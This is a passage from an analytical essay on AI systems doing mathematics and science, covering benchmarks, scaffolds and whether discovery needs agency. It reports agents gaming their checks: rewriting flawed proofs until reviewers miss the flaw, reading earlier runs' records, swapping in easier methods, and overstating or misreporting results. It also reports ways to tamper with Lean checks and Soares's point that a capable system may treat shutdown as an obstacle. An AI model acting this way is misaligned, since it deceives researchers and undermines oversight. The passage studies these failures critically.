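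In AlphaEvolve, code chooses the steps and the model fills them in. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that almost reverses this. A coordinating agent discusses a research question with a mathematician and proposes goals. Once the mathematician approves them, other agents decide whether to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Fixed rules determine when their work is finished. A coding agent cannot finish until its tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts the code, and a report needs every reviewer's approval.

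The research organisation Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose answers code can check. The system's only goal was to solve each problem, and it could not ask anyone for help. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), then a record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its underlying model, scored 19% in Epoch's standard scaffold.

That difference is large, but the test cannot show what caused it. Epoch's scaffold limits how much text a model can generate, whereas the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work for up to 48 hours. It also had its own tools for searching the literature. The extra computing, the tools, the reviews and the freedom to plan may all have helped.

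No formal checker examined the system's proofs. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on a question about finite groups from the *Kourovka Notebook*, a collection of unsolved problems. The system produced a proof, and one of its reviewer agents found a flaw in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he revised and generalised. A loop that kept only successful proofs would have discarded the flawed one. Other mathematicians found the system less useful, and people were still checking some of its other proofs when Zheng and colleagues published their paper.

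### Open problems on a fixed budget

Published successes don't show how often a system fails. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026. The resulting set contains 68 conjectures stated in Lean. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

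Within that limit, the models could run any command on an isolated computer, keep notes, consult mathematics papers and hand parts of the work to other agents, all without human guidance. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none. The run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

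One of the five was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some constant fraction of 2ⁿ, which would make powers of two close to the best possible. Astra disproved this by constructing sets in which the largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. This cost $405 in the main run, which was over the limit, so the solution did not count towards its score.

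Lean checked all five solutions, so they are almost certainly correct. Mathematicians still had to work out which of the ideas in them were new. The results show what an agent can do when it is free to choose its own steps, but Epoch did not run a fixed search on the same problems, so it is unclear whether that freedom was necessary.

Requiring a formal proof may also understate a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. An agent with a $300 budget might find a correct argument but run out of money before Lean could check it.

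### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's results from October 2026 are far more numerous but harder to interpret. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and each result used on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions.

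A fixed procedure could be a single long prompt or a loop that calls the model hundreds of times, and the model might choose nearly every step or very few. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so the release is weak evidence for either side of the argument about agents. It also doesn't give a reliable success rate. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and a family can contain several results.

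Formal checking covered less than half of the work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or about 22%. The two figures roughly agree if each of the 372 families has one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156.

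Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found problems. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error. But some of the work has had independent confirmation of a sort. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of solutions to 68 open conjectures, listed 17 as solved by 29 October, and OpenAI's release included solutions to many of them.

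Even a perfect formal check does not establish that a result is new or important. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions that a model had found and then formalised in Lean. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case from January in which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, one of which had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

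### Somebody has to write the score

AlphaEvolve's evaluator for circle packing is easy to write because checking whether two circles overlap is simple. Most evaluators take more work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve in their own fields and spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding rewards that led to valid solutions. The paper compares this to ordinary scientific work, where many details of an experiment become clear only after the first results come in.

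Many questions have no quick way to check an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solving most open problems in mathematics means proving a general statement, while an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's can only test a specific object, such as a graph or an arrangement of circles. Lean extends automatic scoring to proofs of any conjecture that people can state in its language. But it doesn't score the choice of conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom say is often the harder part of research.

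Laboratory science is harder to automate this way. An evaluator could not have scored the claim that tumours need MELK, because no existing program simulates a cancer cell well enough. A trained model could estimate the score, but the search would tend to find candidates whose estimated scores are too high, a problem that also affects estimates of information gain. A fixed loop is even harder to use for research that has no agreed score.

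### What a search does with a faulty score

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep whatever exploits a mistake in the scoring. Suppose the evaluator for circle packing ignores overlaps of up to 0.00001, to allow for rounding errors. A program can enlarge every radius by half that amount. With 26 circles, this raises the sum of the radii by 26 × 0.000005, or 0.00013, which is more than the 0.00012 difference between AlphaEvolve's result and ShinkaEvolve's. Even such a small tolerance could therefore produce a new "record" without a better arrangement.

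This can happen without an agent. The language model might enlarge the circles by accident, and the selection rule would keep the resulting program because it scored well. Removing goals from the model therefore doesn't protect a search from a badly written score, although people can read the score and correct it.

Benchmarks have similar weaknesses. HorizonMath, a set of unsolved mathematical problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known number to high precision. A program could pass by just containing the number, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. Errors in a benchmark can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, then revised 135 and removed 12. The co-mathematician scored its 48% before these corrections.

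Lean removes most doubts about whether a proof is correct, but not about whether it proves the intended statement. Adamczewski and Bloom re-examined the nine Erdős results from AlphaProof Nexus and found that they covered parts or versions of seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. One problem asked about "density", which has several meanings in mathematics, and the system had settled the problem for only some of them.

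Scores are also noisy. If a search tests 100 programs on 30 questions each, and every program has a long-run accuracy of 50%, the luckiest will probably get about 22 right, and the search will select it with an apparent accuracy of 73%. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when they used automated searches to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. *ScienceFlow* describes the same problem in Meta's study, where gaps between validation scores and final test scores could mislead the search.

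Using another language model as the judge causes different errors. In the co-mathematician, an agent that could not repair a flawed proof sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewer agents no longer detected the flaw. Zheng and colleagues say this was relatively rare, but the surviving errors were also hard for people to find. At other times the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning became less sensible with each round.

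An agent that can run commands can also interfere with the checker. It might alter its copy of Lean's library, redefine a word in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Epoch's tests guard against all of these. The agent works on an isolated machine, and only the text of its proof moves to another, where a clean copy of Lean compares the statement with the original and checks every step. This takes little effort because a proof is complete in itself, whereas checking a laboratory result from the beginning requires repeating the experiment.

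## Open-ended research by autonomous agents

When no program can score a result, a research system has to judge its own progress. It must decide whether a failed experiment means the hypothesis is wrong or the test was poor, and whether its findings are good enough for it to stop. Nobody knows how to write a complete set of rules for these decisions in advance, so an autonomous agent should have its largest advantage over a fixed pipeline in this kind of research.

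### Who ran the experiments

In 2026, *Nature* published papers on three systems that cover much of the research cycle. The Japanese company Sakana AI built one of them, the AI Scientist, with researchers at several universities. It does machine-learning research, where an experiment is a program that the system can run itself. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes a paper.

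The first version started from human-written code templates, and its experiments were often short-sighted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a second version that needs no templates. It uses a tree search to write and refine many variants of its code, and bases later experiments on the variants that worked best. A manager component moves the project through several stages. Sakana AI says it set out to build an agent, while the *Nature* paper calls the system a pipeline. Both descriptions are partly right, because the stages are fixed but the model proposes its own ideas and experiments.

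In 2025, the developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. According to *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*, none of the three met the standard of the main conference. Trehan and Chopra (2026) note in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that Sakana's researchers had also helped choose the topics, by picking three promising ideas from 40 that the system had generated.

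Google's Co-Scientist has mostly worked on biomedical questions. A scientist sets the research goal, and several agents built on the language model Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the best ones. The tournament resembles the scored searches used in mathematics, but a language model assigns the scores and there is no equivalent of Lean to check the winner. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, Co-Scientist proposed new uses for existing drugs. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026) reports that oncologists reviewed these proposals and selected some for testing, and that experiments on cells then supported them. The successes therefore depended on the oncologists' selection as well as the system's proposals.

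Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, covers more of the cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) describes how his team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed drugs that might help, people tested them in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and proposed follow-up experiments. Its suggestions included KL001, an experimental drug that nobody had given to a person or proposed for this disease, according to FutureHouse (2025). The evidence so far comes from cells, so it doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

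Both biomedical systems consist of agents, but they divide the work between software and people much as Bengio and his co-authors want. The software proposes hypotheses and interprets results, while people choose the disease and do the laboratory work. A Nature Asia press release calls both systems assistants, which fits King's definition of an assistant as a system that works under close human direction. Their results support the claim that AI can contribute to biology without controlling a laboratory. But because agents generated the hypotheses, the results are not evidence that a system without goals could have generated the same ones.

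### Two unpublished questions

The AI Scientist's workshop paper is weak evidence of research ability, partly because peer review is inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

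Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and gave each question to an agent. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper. Since the findings were not online, the agents could not look them up or have learned them in training.

One group, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits one at a time. The other, which included researchers at the University of Toronto, asked for a detector that warns when a certain kind of prediction model has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

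Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold in which the model chooses its own steps. Each agent had internet access, $3,000 for model use and further credits for running experiments. It had six days to work, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to other agents, check its remaining time and money, and ask several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

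The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The ability to fix unforeseen errors is the clearest benefit of autonomy in any of these tests, because a fixed pipeline can only repair the faults its programmers thought of.

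The agents also tested their own claims. In the personality study, the agent compared its method with a competing method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The other agent briefly appeared to have a positive result, but it checked the statistics and found an error.

Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But they found that the agents had chosen data and experiments poorly, contributed little new and written papers that were very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

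The study has some weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases matter less because the papers were not close to acceptance.

A bigger limitation for the question of agency is that Kirgis and his co-authors did not give the same model the same questions in a fixed pipeline. The study measures how far these agents were from producing a publishable paper, but without that comparison it cannot measure how much autonomy contributed to their results.

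### Published results and invented laws

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers far more subjects, with 40 tasks from ten fields. Each task is based on a published paper that the agent cannot see. The agent receives a question, raw data and related papers, and must produce its own analysis and report. In one astronomy task, it uses measurements of two black holes to set limits on a hypothetical type of very light particle. Another language model, GPT-5.1, grades the report against criteria that experts drew up from the hidden paper. A score of 50 means that the report is as good as that paper.

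The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. Taking the highest score by any agent on each task raises the average to only about 25. Every agent scored above 70 for professionalism, so the reports looked better than they were. Most failures came from unsuitable experimental methods, evidence that did not match the original paper's, or a missing central finding, rather than from a lack of usable output.

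In one quantum-computing task, for example, agents had to estimate how accurately a quantum processor had carried out random sequences of operations. The top agent scored 27.45. It correctly found that accuracy fell as the sequences got longer, but it left out several independent checks and never built the model of individual errors that the original paper used to explain the decline.

These scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat. The benchmark allows for results better than the original paper's, but its criteria come from that paper, so an agent that uses a different but equally good method could lose marks. But the hidden papers are public, and a model may have seen some of them in training, which could raise its scores.

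ARIA, a British agency that funds research, avoided this second problem by inventing laws of nature. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system that explores five simulated worlds representing chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments for discovering them.

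Albert divides the research between five roles:

- The Explorer makes the first observations.
- The Theorist proposes several hypotheses and designs experiments to test them.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next, or submits a theory if it judges the work complete.
- The Technician runs the chosen experiment.
- The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long.

After the Explorer's first observations, code repeats the cycle from Theorist to Technician for up to 24 hours. The code fixes the order of roles, but a model decides what to test and when to stop.

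With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. Newer models did much better than those from six months earlier.

This is the most encouraging result for autonomous discovery among these tests, because the models could not have remembered the rules and received no score while they worked. But ARIA made success easier. The instruments always worked, and ARIA did not penalize wrong rules in a submitted theory. It also ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one run has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three.

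Agents that can act freely may also raise their scores without doing the research, which makes good results harder to trust. In ARIA's early runs, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

### How much depends on the scaffold

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that giving the same model a better scaffold would not be enough to fix agents' shortcomings. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks have a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. One of these is to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of a simulated solution by adding reagents and observing the results. Another is to work out a molecule's structure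 from its spectra, the same kind of problem that DENDRAL tackled.

The agents did well when the procedure was known, and some got nearly perfect scores. No agent reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested three language models, each in two scaffolds. They gave the models separate questions to measure their knowledge and reasoning in each domain, and fitted a statistical model to predict when an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

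The 1.5% figure is not evidence about whether autonomy matters, because the comparison included no fixed pipeline. The language model chose every step in both scaffolds, which were almost the same. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and its instructions to the tools as a single text, and in the other it issued the instructions in a structured format. Such a small difference could not explain much of the variation. The models differed far more, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

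Scaffolds seem to matter more when they differ more. *ResearchClawBench* allows a rough comparison, because several of its systems use the same model:

| Model | Scaffold | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ResearchHarness, a minimal scaffold | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoScientist v0.1.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 16.6 |
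| GPT-5.4 | ResearchClaw | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoScientist v0.0.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ARIS Codex | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Nanobot | 12.8 |

GPT-5.4's best score across scaffolds was 6 points above its worst. Seventeen models in the minimal scaffold scored from 12.4 to 20.7, a range of 8.3 points, so choosing a good scaffold made nearly as much difference as choosing a good model. Still, no combination scored close to 50. The table doesn't show whether the better scaffolds gave the model more freedom or less.

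ARIA directly tested one kind of extra freedom. Albert had to mix 40 imaginary compounds into the best material it could while paying for each experiment. In the simplest configuration, the model could only use the instruments. In others, it could also write and run its own programs, keep notes on good strategies between runs, or do both. ARIA ran each configuration 50 times with each of four models and found surprisingly little automatic benefit from either addition. Some of the programs were useful optimisers, while others led to hours of debugging.

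### Stopping early and failing to turn back

Some of the agents' failures seem to come from too little agency. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. A system that more strongly preferred a good paper to a bad one would presumably have kept working. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, and people had to tell it to continue each time.

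Persistence can also come from the software around the model. Kirgis and his co-authors repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This time, an ordinary loop checked whether any of the budgets had run out and, if not, restarted the model with a fresh review of its draft. The system spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The paper had many of the same faults as before, although this agent did find a real dataset to test its detector on. A single run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that stopping early was not the main problem.

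The agents also rarely went back to try a new approach. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring approaches but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Both agents could delegate work to other agents that had not seen the failed attempts, and did so for other jobs, but seldom to start again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed, since these required a paper and did not allow an agent to report failure.

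More agency might help here, because a system that kept track of its final goal over several days would have a reason to abandon work that didn't serve it. But a few lines of code might work just as well. The scaffold could count rejections and, after three, restart the project with a new hypothesis and an empty memory. The AI reviewers that read the agents' drafts rejected every version over 15 rounds, so this rule would have taken effect early.

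Restarting the system after each rejection would work only if the reviewer can recognise good research. A reviewer that rejects everything would keep the system restarting until the money ran out. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether these reviewers would accept a good one.

Trehan and Chopra saw agents abandon difficult work in another way. Their system used six language-model agents for successive stages of research, from the initial idea to the outline of a paper, while the coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. They tried four machine-learning ideas, and three failed. One project was meant to combine two advanced methods for predicting and planning in a simulated environment. When training took too long, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler, more familiar method that could run but no longer tested the idea.

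The fourth project produced a paper on why one method fails to detect attempts to get around a model's safety training. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. People still directed much of the work. One of the six agents was supposed to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but Trehan and Chopra ended most failed experiments themselves.

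To compensate for the agent's lack of persistence, they mostly propose moving more decisions into the scaffold. They recommend checking the output of every stage, separating the writing of code from its execution, and logging everything. They made no controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much each change would help.

### Weak judgement and ignored evidence

More persistence would probably not have fixed the detector paper's central faults, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have made the paper longer. The agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The data were also unsuitable, because the agent had created most of the differences between old and new data artificially.

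The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the data was artificial and hand-picked. But the reviewers listed serious and trivial problems together, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents usually added caveats or narrowed a claim instead of running the different experiment they needed. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

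Trehan and Chopra describe even more basic errors. In one case, a system's version of an existing method performed 95% below published results, but the system still compared a new method with it, which made the comparison meaningless. Their agents also tended to announce success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human ratings rewards this optimism. Kirgis and colleagues, who used newer models, found no significant attempt to disguise bad results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error.

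Ríos-García and his co-authors measured how often agents ignore evidence. They took written records of agents' reasoning, labelled steps such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief, and mapped how the steps depended on one another. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and then didn't use it. In the MELK case, this would be like learning that OTS167 still works on cells without MELK and still developing it as a MELK drug. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of the records, and used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%.

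These percentages are based on what the agents wrote, so they could omit evidence that influenced a model without appearing in its text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, did the labelling, and its labels matched human experts' labels about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 records. The models' age is a more serious concern, because the agents in the later study by Kirgis and colleagues did drop claims that their experiments contradicted. Newer models may therefore ignore evidence less often.

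In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues tried to help the agents by starting them partway through an earlier successful run. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two correct steps were enough to improve the results. On the ion and molecule tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They were also unreliable on these tasks, with less than a 5% chance of succeeding four to six times in a row. For comparison, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row about 3% of the time.

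Giving an agent more actions, longer plans or a stronger goal would not directly fix any of this, because weighing evidence is inference. A stronger goal could make it worse, since an agent whose main goal is to get a paper accepted has a reason to play down results that hurt the paper's chances.

This gives some support to Bengio and his co-authors' proposal to separate the system that judges the evidence from the one that pursues the result. The support is indirect, since nobody has tested their Predictor on such problems. Separating the two also doesn't determine who acts on the judgment. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers were separate from the agents' main work and mostly right, but the agents decided how to respond. Letting the reviewers block a report doesn't fully solve this, since some of the co-mathematician's proofs still had disguised flaws.

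## Whether discovery requires learning from the results of actions

Better prediction might correct the poor judgement of today's research agents without giving them more agency. Several writers doubt this because they think a system learns to explain and predict well by acting and learning from the results. They argue that a system without agency would therefore be less intelligent than an agent, not just slower. If they are right, Scientist AI would do worse than agents at the part of research its designers care about most.

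### Actions inside the machine

Branwen makes the most detailed case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He counts almost any choice as an action, including choices about how to compute an answer, and he sorts them into five levels:

| Where the action happens | What the system chooses | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to compute, when to consult a memory | The answer to one question |
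| Inside training | Which examples to learn from next, how far to adjust each weight | The network's weights |
| In the choice of data | Which new examples to request | The training data |
| In network design | The number and type of layers, and other settings | The next network |
| In the environment | Which experiment to run or which move to make | The world, or a simulation of it |

Branwen argues that a system predicts better when it can choose what to focus on and which data to learn from. An image classifier improves if it can focus on the ambiguous part of a photograph, and improves further if it can request more photographs of the animals it confuses. Choosing the data can greatly reduce the amount needed, as in the search for a toxic dose.

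Developers have adopted much of this list. Attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, is now standard in language models, and AlphaFold uses it too. But a network learns where to attend from its prediction errors, in the same training that sets its other parameters, and the choice affects only its own answer. Many of Branwen's examples are like this. They are good evidence that flexible computation helps prediction, but they have little bearing on whether a predictor needs preferences about the world. That question depends on actions in the environment and on the choice of which new data to collect.

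### Comparing the best possible systems

Branwen's point that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions is the basis of what he calls a trivial proof. If V(π) measures how well a system does when it follows the policy π, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi), \qquad \text{because } \Pi_{\text{tool}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{agent}}$$

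where the two Πs are the sets of all possible agents and all possible tools. The best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it.

The inequality is correct, but developers cannot pick the best member of either set. They get whatever their training finds with limited data and computing power, and a larger set is harder to search. Curve fitting has the same problem. A ninth-degree polynomial can reproduce any straight line, so the best such polynomial is never worse than the best line. But if a chemist fits such a polynomial to ten noisy measurements of a linear relationship, the curve will pass through all ten points and may swing wildly between them. A line fitted to the same points will usually predict an eleventh measurement better.

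Branwen accepts much of this. He writes that agents are harder to build, may need more data, and can take much more computing power to train. He also calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But he claims that agents perform better in the long run, and that their advantage probably grows as computers and datasets get bigger.

With unlimited resources, however, the proof also works in reverse, because a scaffold could imitate any agent by using a perfect predictor of that agent's next action. The learned part would still be a predictor, so the proof can't show that the learned part needs goals. The practical question is how much ability each kind of training produces for the same money.

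Learning by prediction has a large advantage over learning from the results of actions because it gets more feedback from each example. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word solution to a problem and has a 1% chance of getting it right. Checking whether the final answer is correct provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, since failure was almost certain. If the model instead learns to predict a correct solution that someone else wrote, training can correct it at every word.

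The computer scientist Boaz Barak has made a similar reply to Branwen. He expects people to build agents and find them useful, and he does not insist that a human approve every step. But he thinks that training on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, so even an agent would get most of its intelligence from a large predictor. He gives the example of GPT-3.5, saying that 99.9% of the computing power went into training the predictor and a light additional stage made it a useful chatbot.

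That proportion is out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. A training stage's share of computing power is also an imperfect guide to how much ability it adds, because a small final stage could add something that the predictor would never have learned, however long it was trained.

### Data that nobody has collected

Branwen's argument is more persuasive when the necessary data do not exist yet. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of those mistakes or of how to recover from them. A model trained on such records can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Scientific papers probably have the same gap, since researchers publish far fewer of their failures than of their successes.

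The data may also contain no successes. Branwen gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. If this takes 20 correct movements in a row, with 10 options for each, random movements will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. A predictor trained on random movements would probably have no successful grips in its training data. A robot that tries its best guess, learns from the result and tries again can do much better, if it gets some sign of progress along the way.

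AlphaGo is his best example. DeepMind first trained it to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore tactics and positions that were not in the human games.

These examples show that a learner needs data about the results of well-chosen actions, but not that it must choose those actions itself or be rewarded for their results. In the MELK experiments, for example, Lin, Giuliano and their colleagues edited the cells, and any model can learn from the published record. Branwen doubts that collecting more data would help a tool much, because people would mostly give it more of what it already has. That fairly describes routine data collection, but it doesn't apply if people run the experiments whose results the predictor's theories disagree about, as Bengio and his co-authors propose.

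AlphaGo also had a perfect simulator, the rules of Go, so it could play a vast number of games without affecting anything outside the computer. Biologists have no such simulator, and trial and error is much less attractive when each trial takes a laboratory several weeks.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A system has to produce different ideas, test them and keep the ones that work. Sutton argues that ordinary generative models produce plenty of variations but can't tell which are good.

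His list of systems capable of true discovery includes AlphaFold, which takes no actions, as well as AlphaGo and Claude Code. He also accepts that people can do the evaluating. His argument therefore supports the need for a test of new ideas more than the need for an agent. AlphaEvolve's fixed loop includes such a test. According to The Decoder, nobody yet knows how far this approach extends beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

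### Letting a predictor use tools

A predictor limited to what it learned in training would be at a disadvantage against an agent that can search a database or run a simulation. Bengio and colleagues answer in an appendix to their 2026 paper that the scaffold can do the searching, under explicit rules that people can audit, and pass the results to the Predictor.

They set three conditions on tool use. It must reduce the Predictor's error on the current question, its results must enter the Predictor only as information to take into account, and it must not train the Predictor to steer the world through its requests. Any new document must go through contextualization first.

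A learned component may choose which tools to use, as long as its reward depends on how much it improves predictions and not on later effects in the world. Suppose developers train it with a question whose answer they know, such as whether OTS167 still works on cells without MELK. The Predictor initially gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. If the tool-chooser finds a paper that raises this to 90%, its reward could be log₂(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.58 bits. A misleading search that lowers the probability to 30% would earn a reward of −1 bit. Whether patients later took the drug would not affect the reward.

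If developers judge tool use only by how much it helps with the current question, they don't reward learning that helps only with later ones. A biologist, for example, may spend months learning a statistical method that does nothing for this week's experiment but improves the next ten years of work. To reward such learning, developers would have to judge tool use by its long-term benefits. That could encourage long-range planning, which is one of the things that can make an information-seeking system dangerous.

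Another disadvantage of fixed rules in a scaffold is that training can't improve them. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. Training improves AlphaZero's judgement of moves and positions, but it can't change the code that looks ahead. Human players also learn how to look ahead. They often think in terms of abstract ideas such as king safety, and experience changes how they learn as well as how they play. Still, AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so the limitation may not matter much where the fixed search suits the problem.

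A learned tool-chooser would make the scaffold more flexible, but Bengio and colleagues leave designing a complete system with tools to later work. They warn that their safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor itself on the downstream results of its interactions.

### Long tasks and persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that agency comes with the ability to finish long tasks. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about feelings or internal states. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

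Long projects in the real world involve many surprises, so a system will rarely finish one unless it keeps returning to its target after setbacks. A system that does this will look as if it wants something. Soares considers this almost a tautology. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one developers had in mind. Human desires led our ancestors to have many descendants, yet people with those same desires invented birth control. A system that is very good at overcoming obstacles might also treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle.

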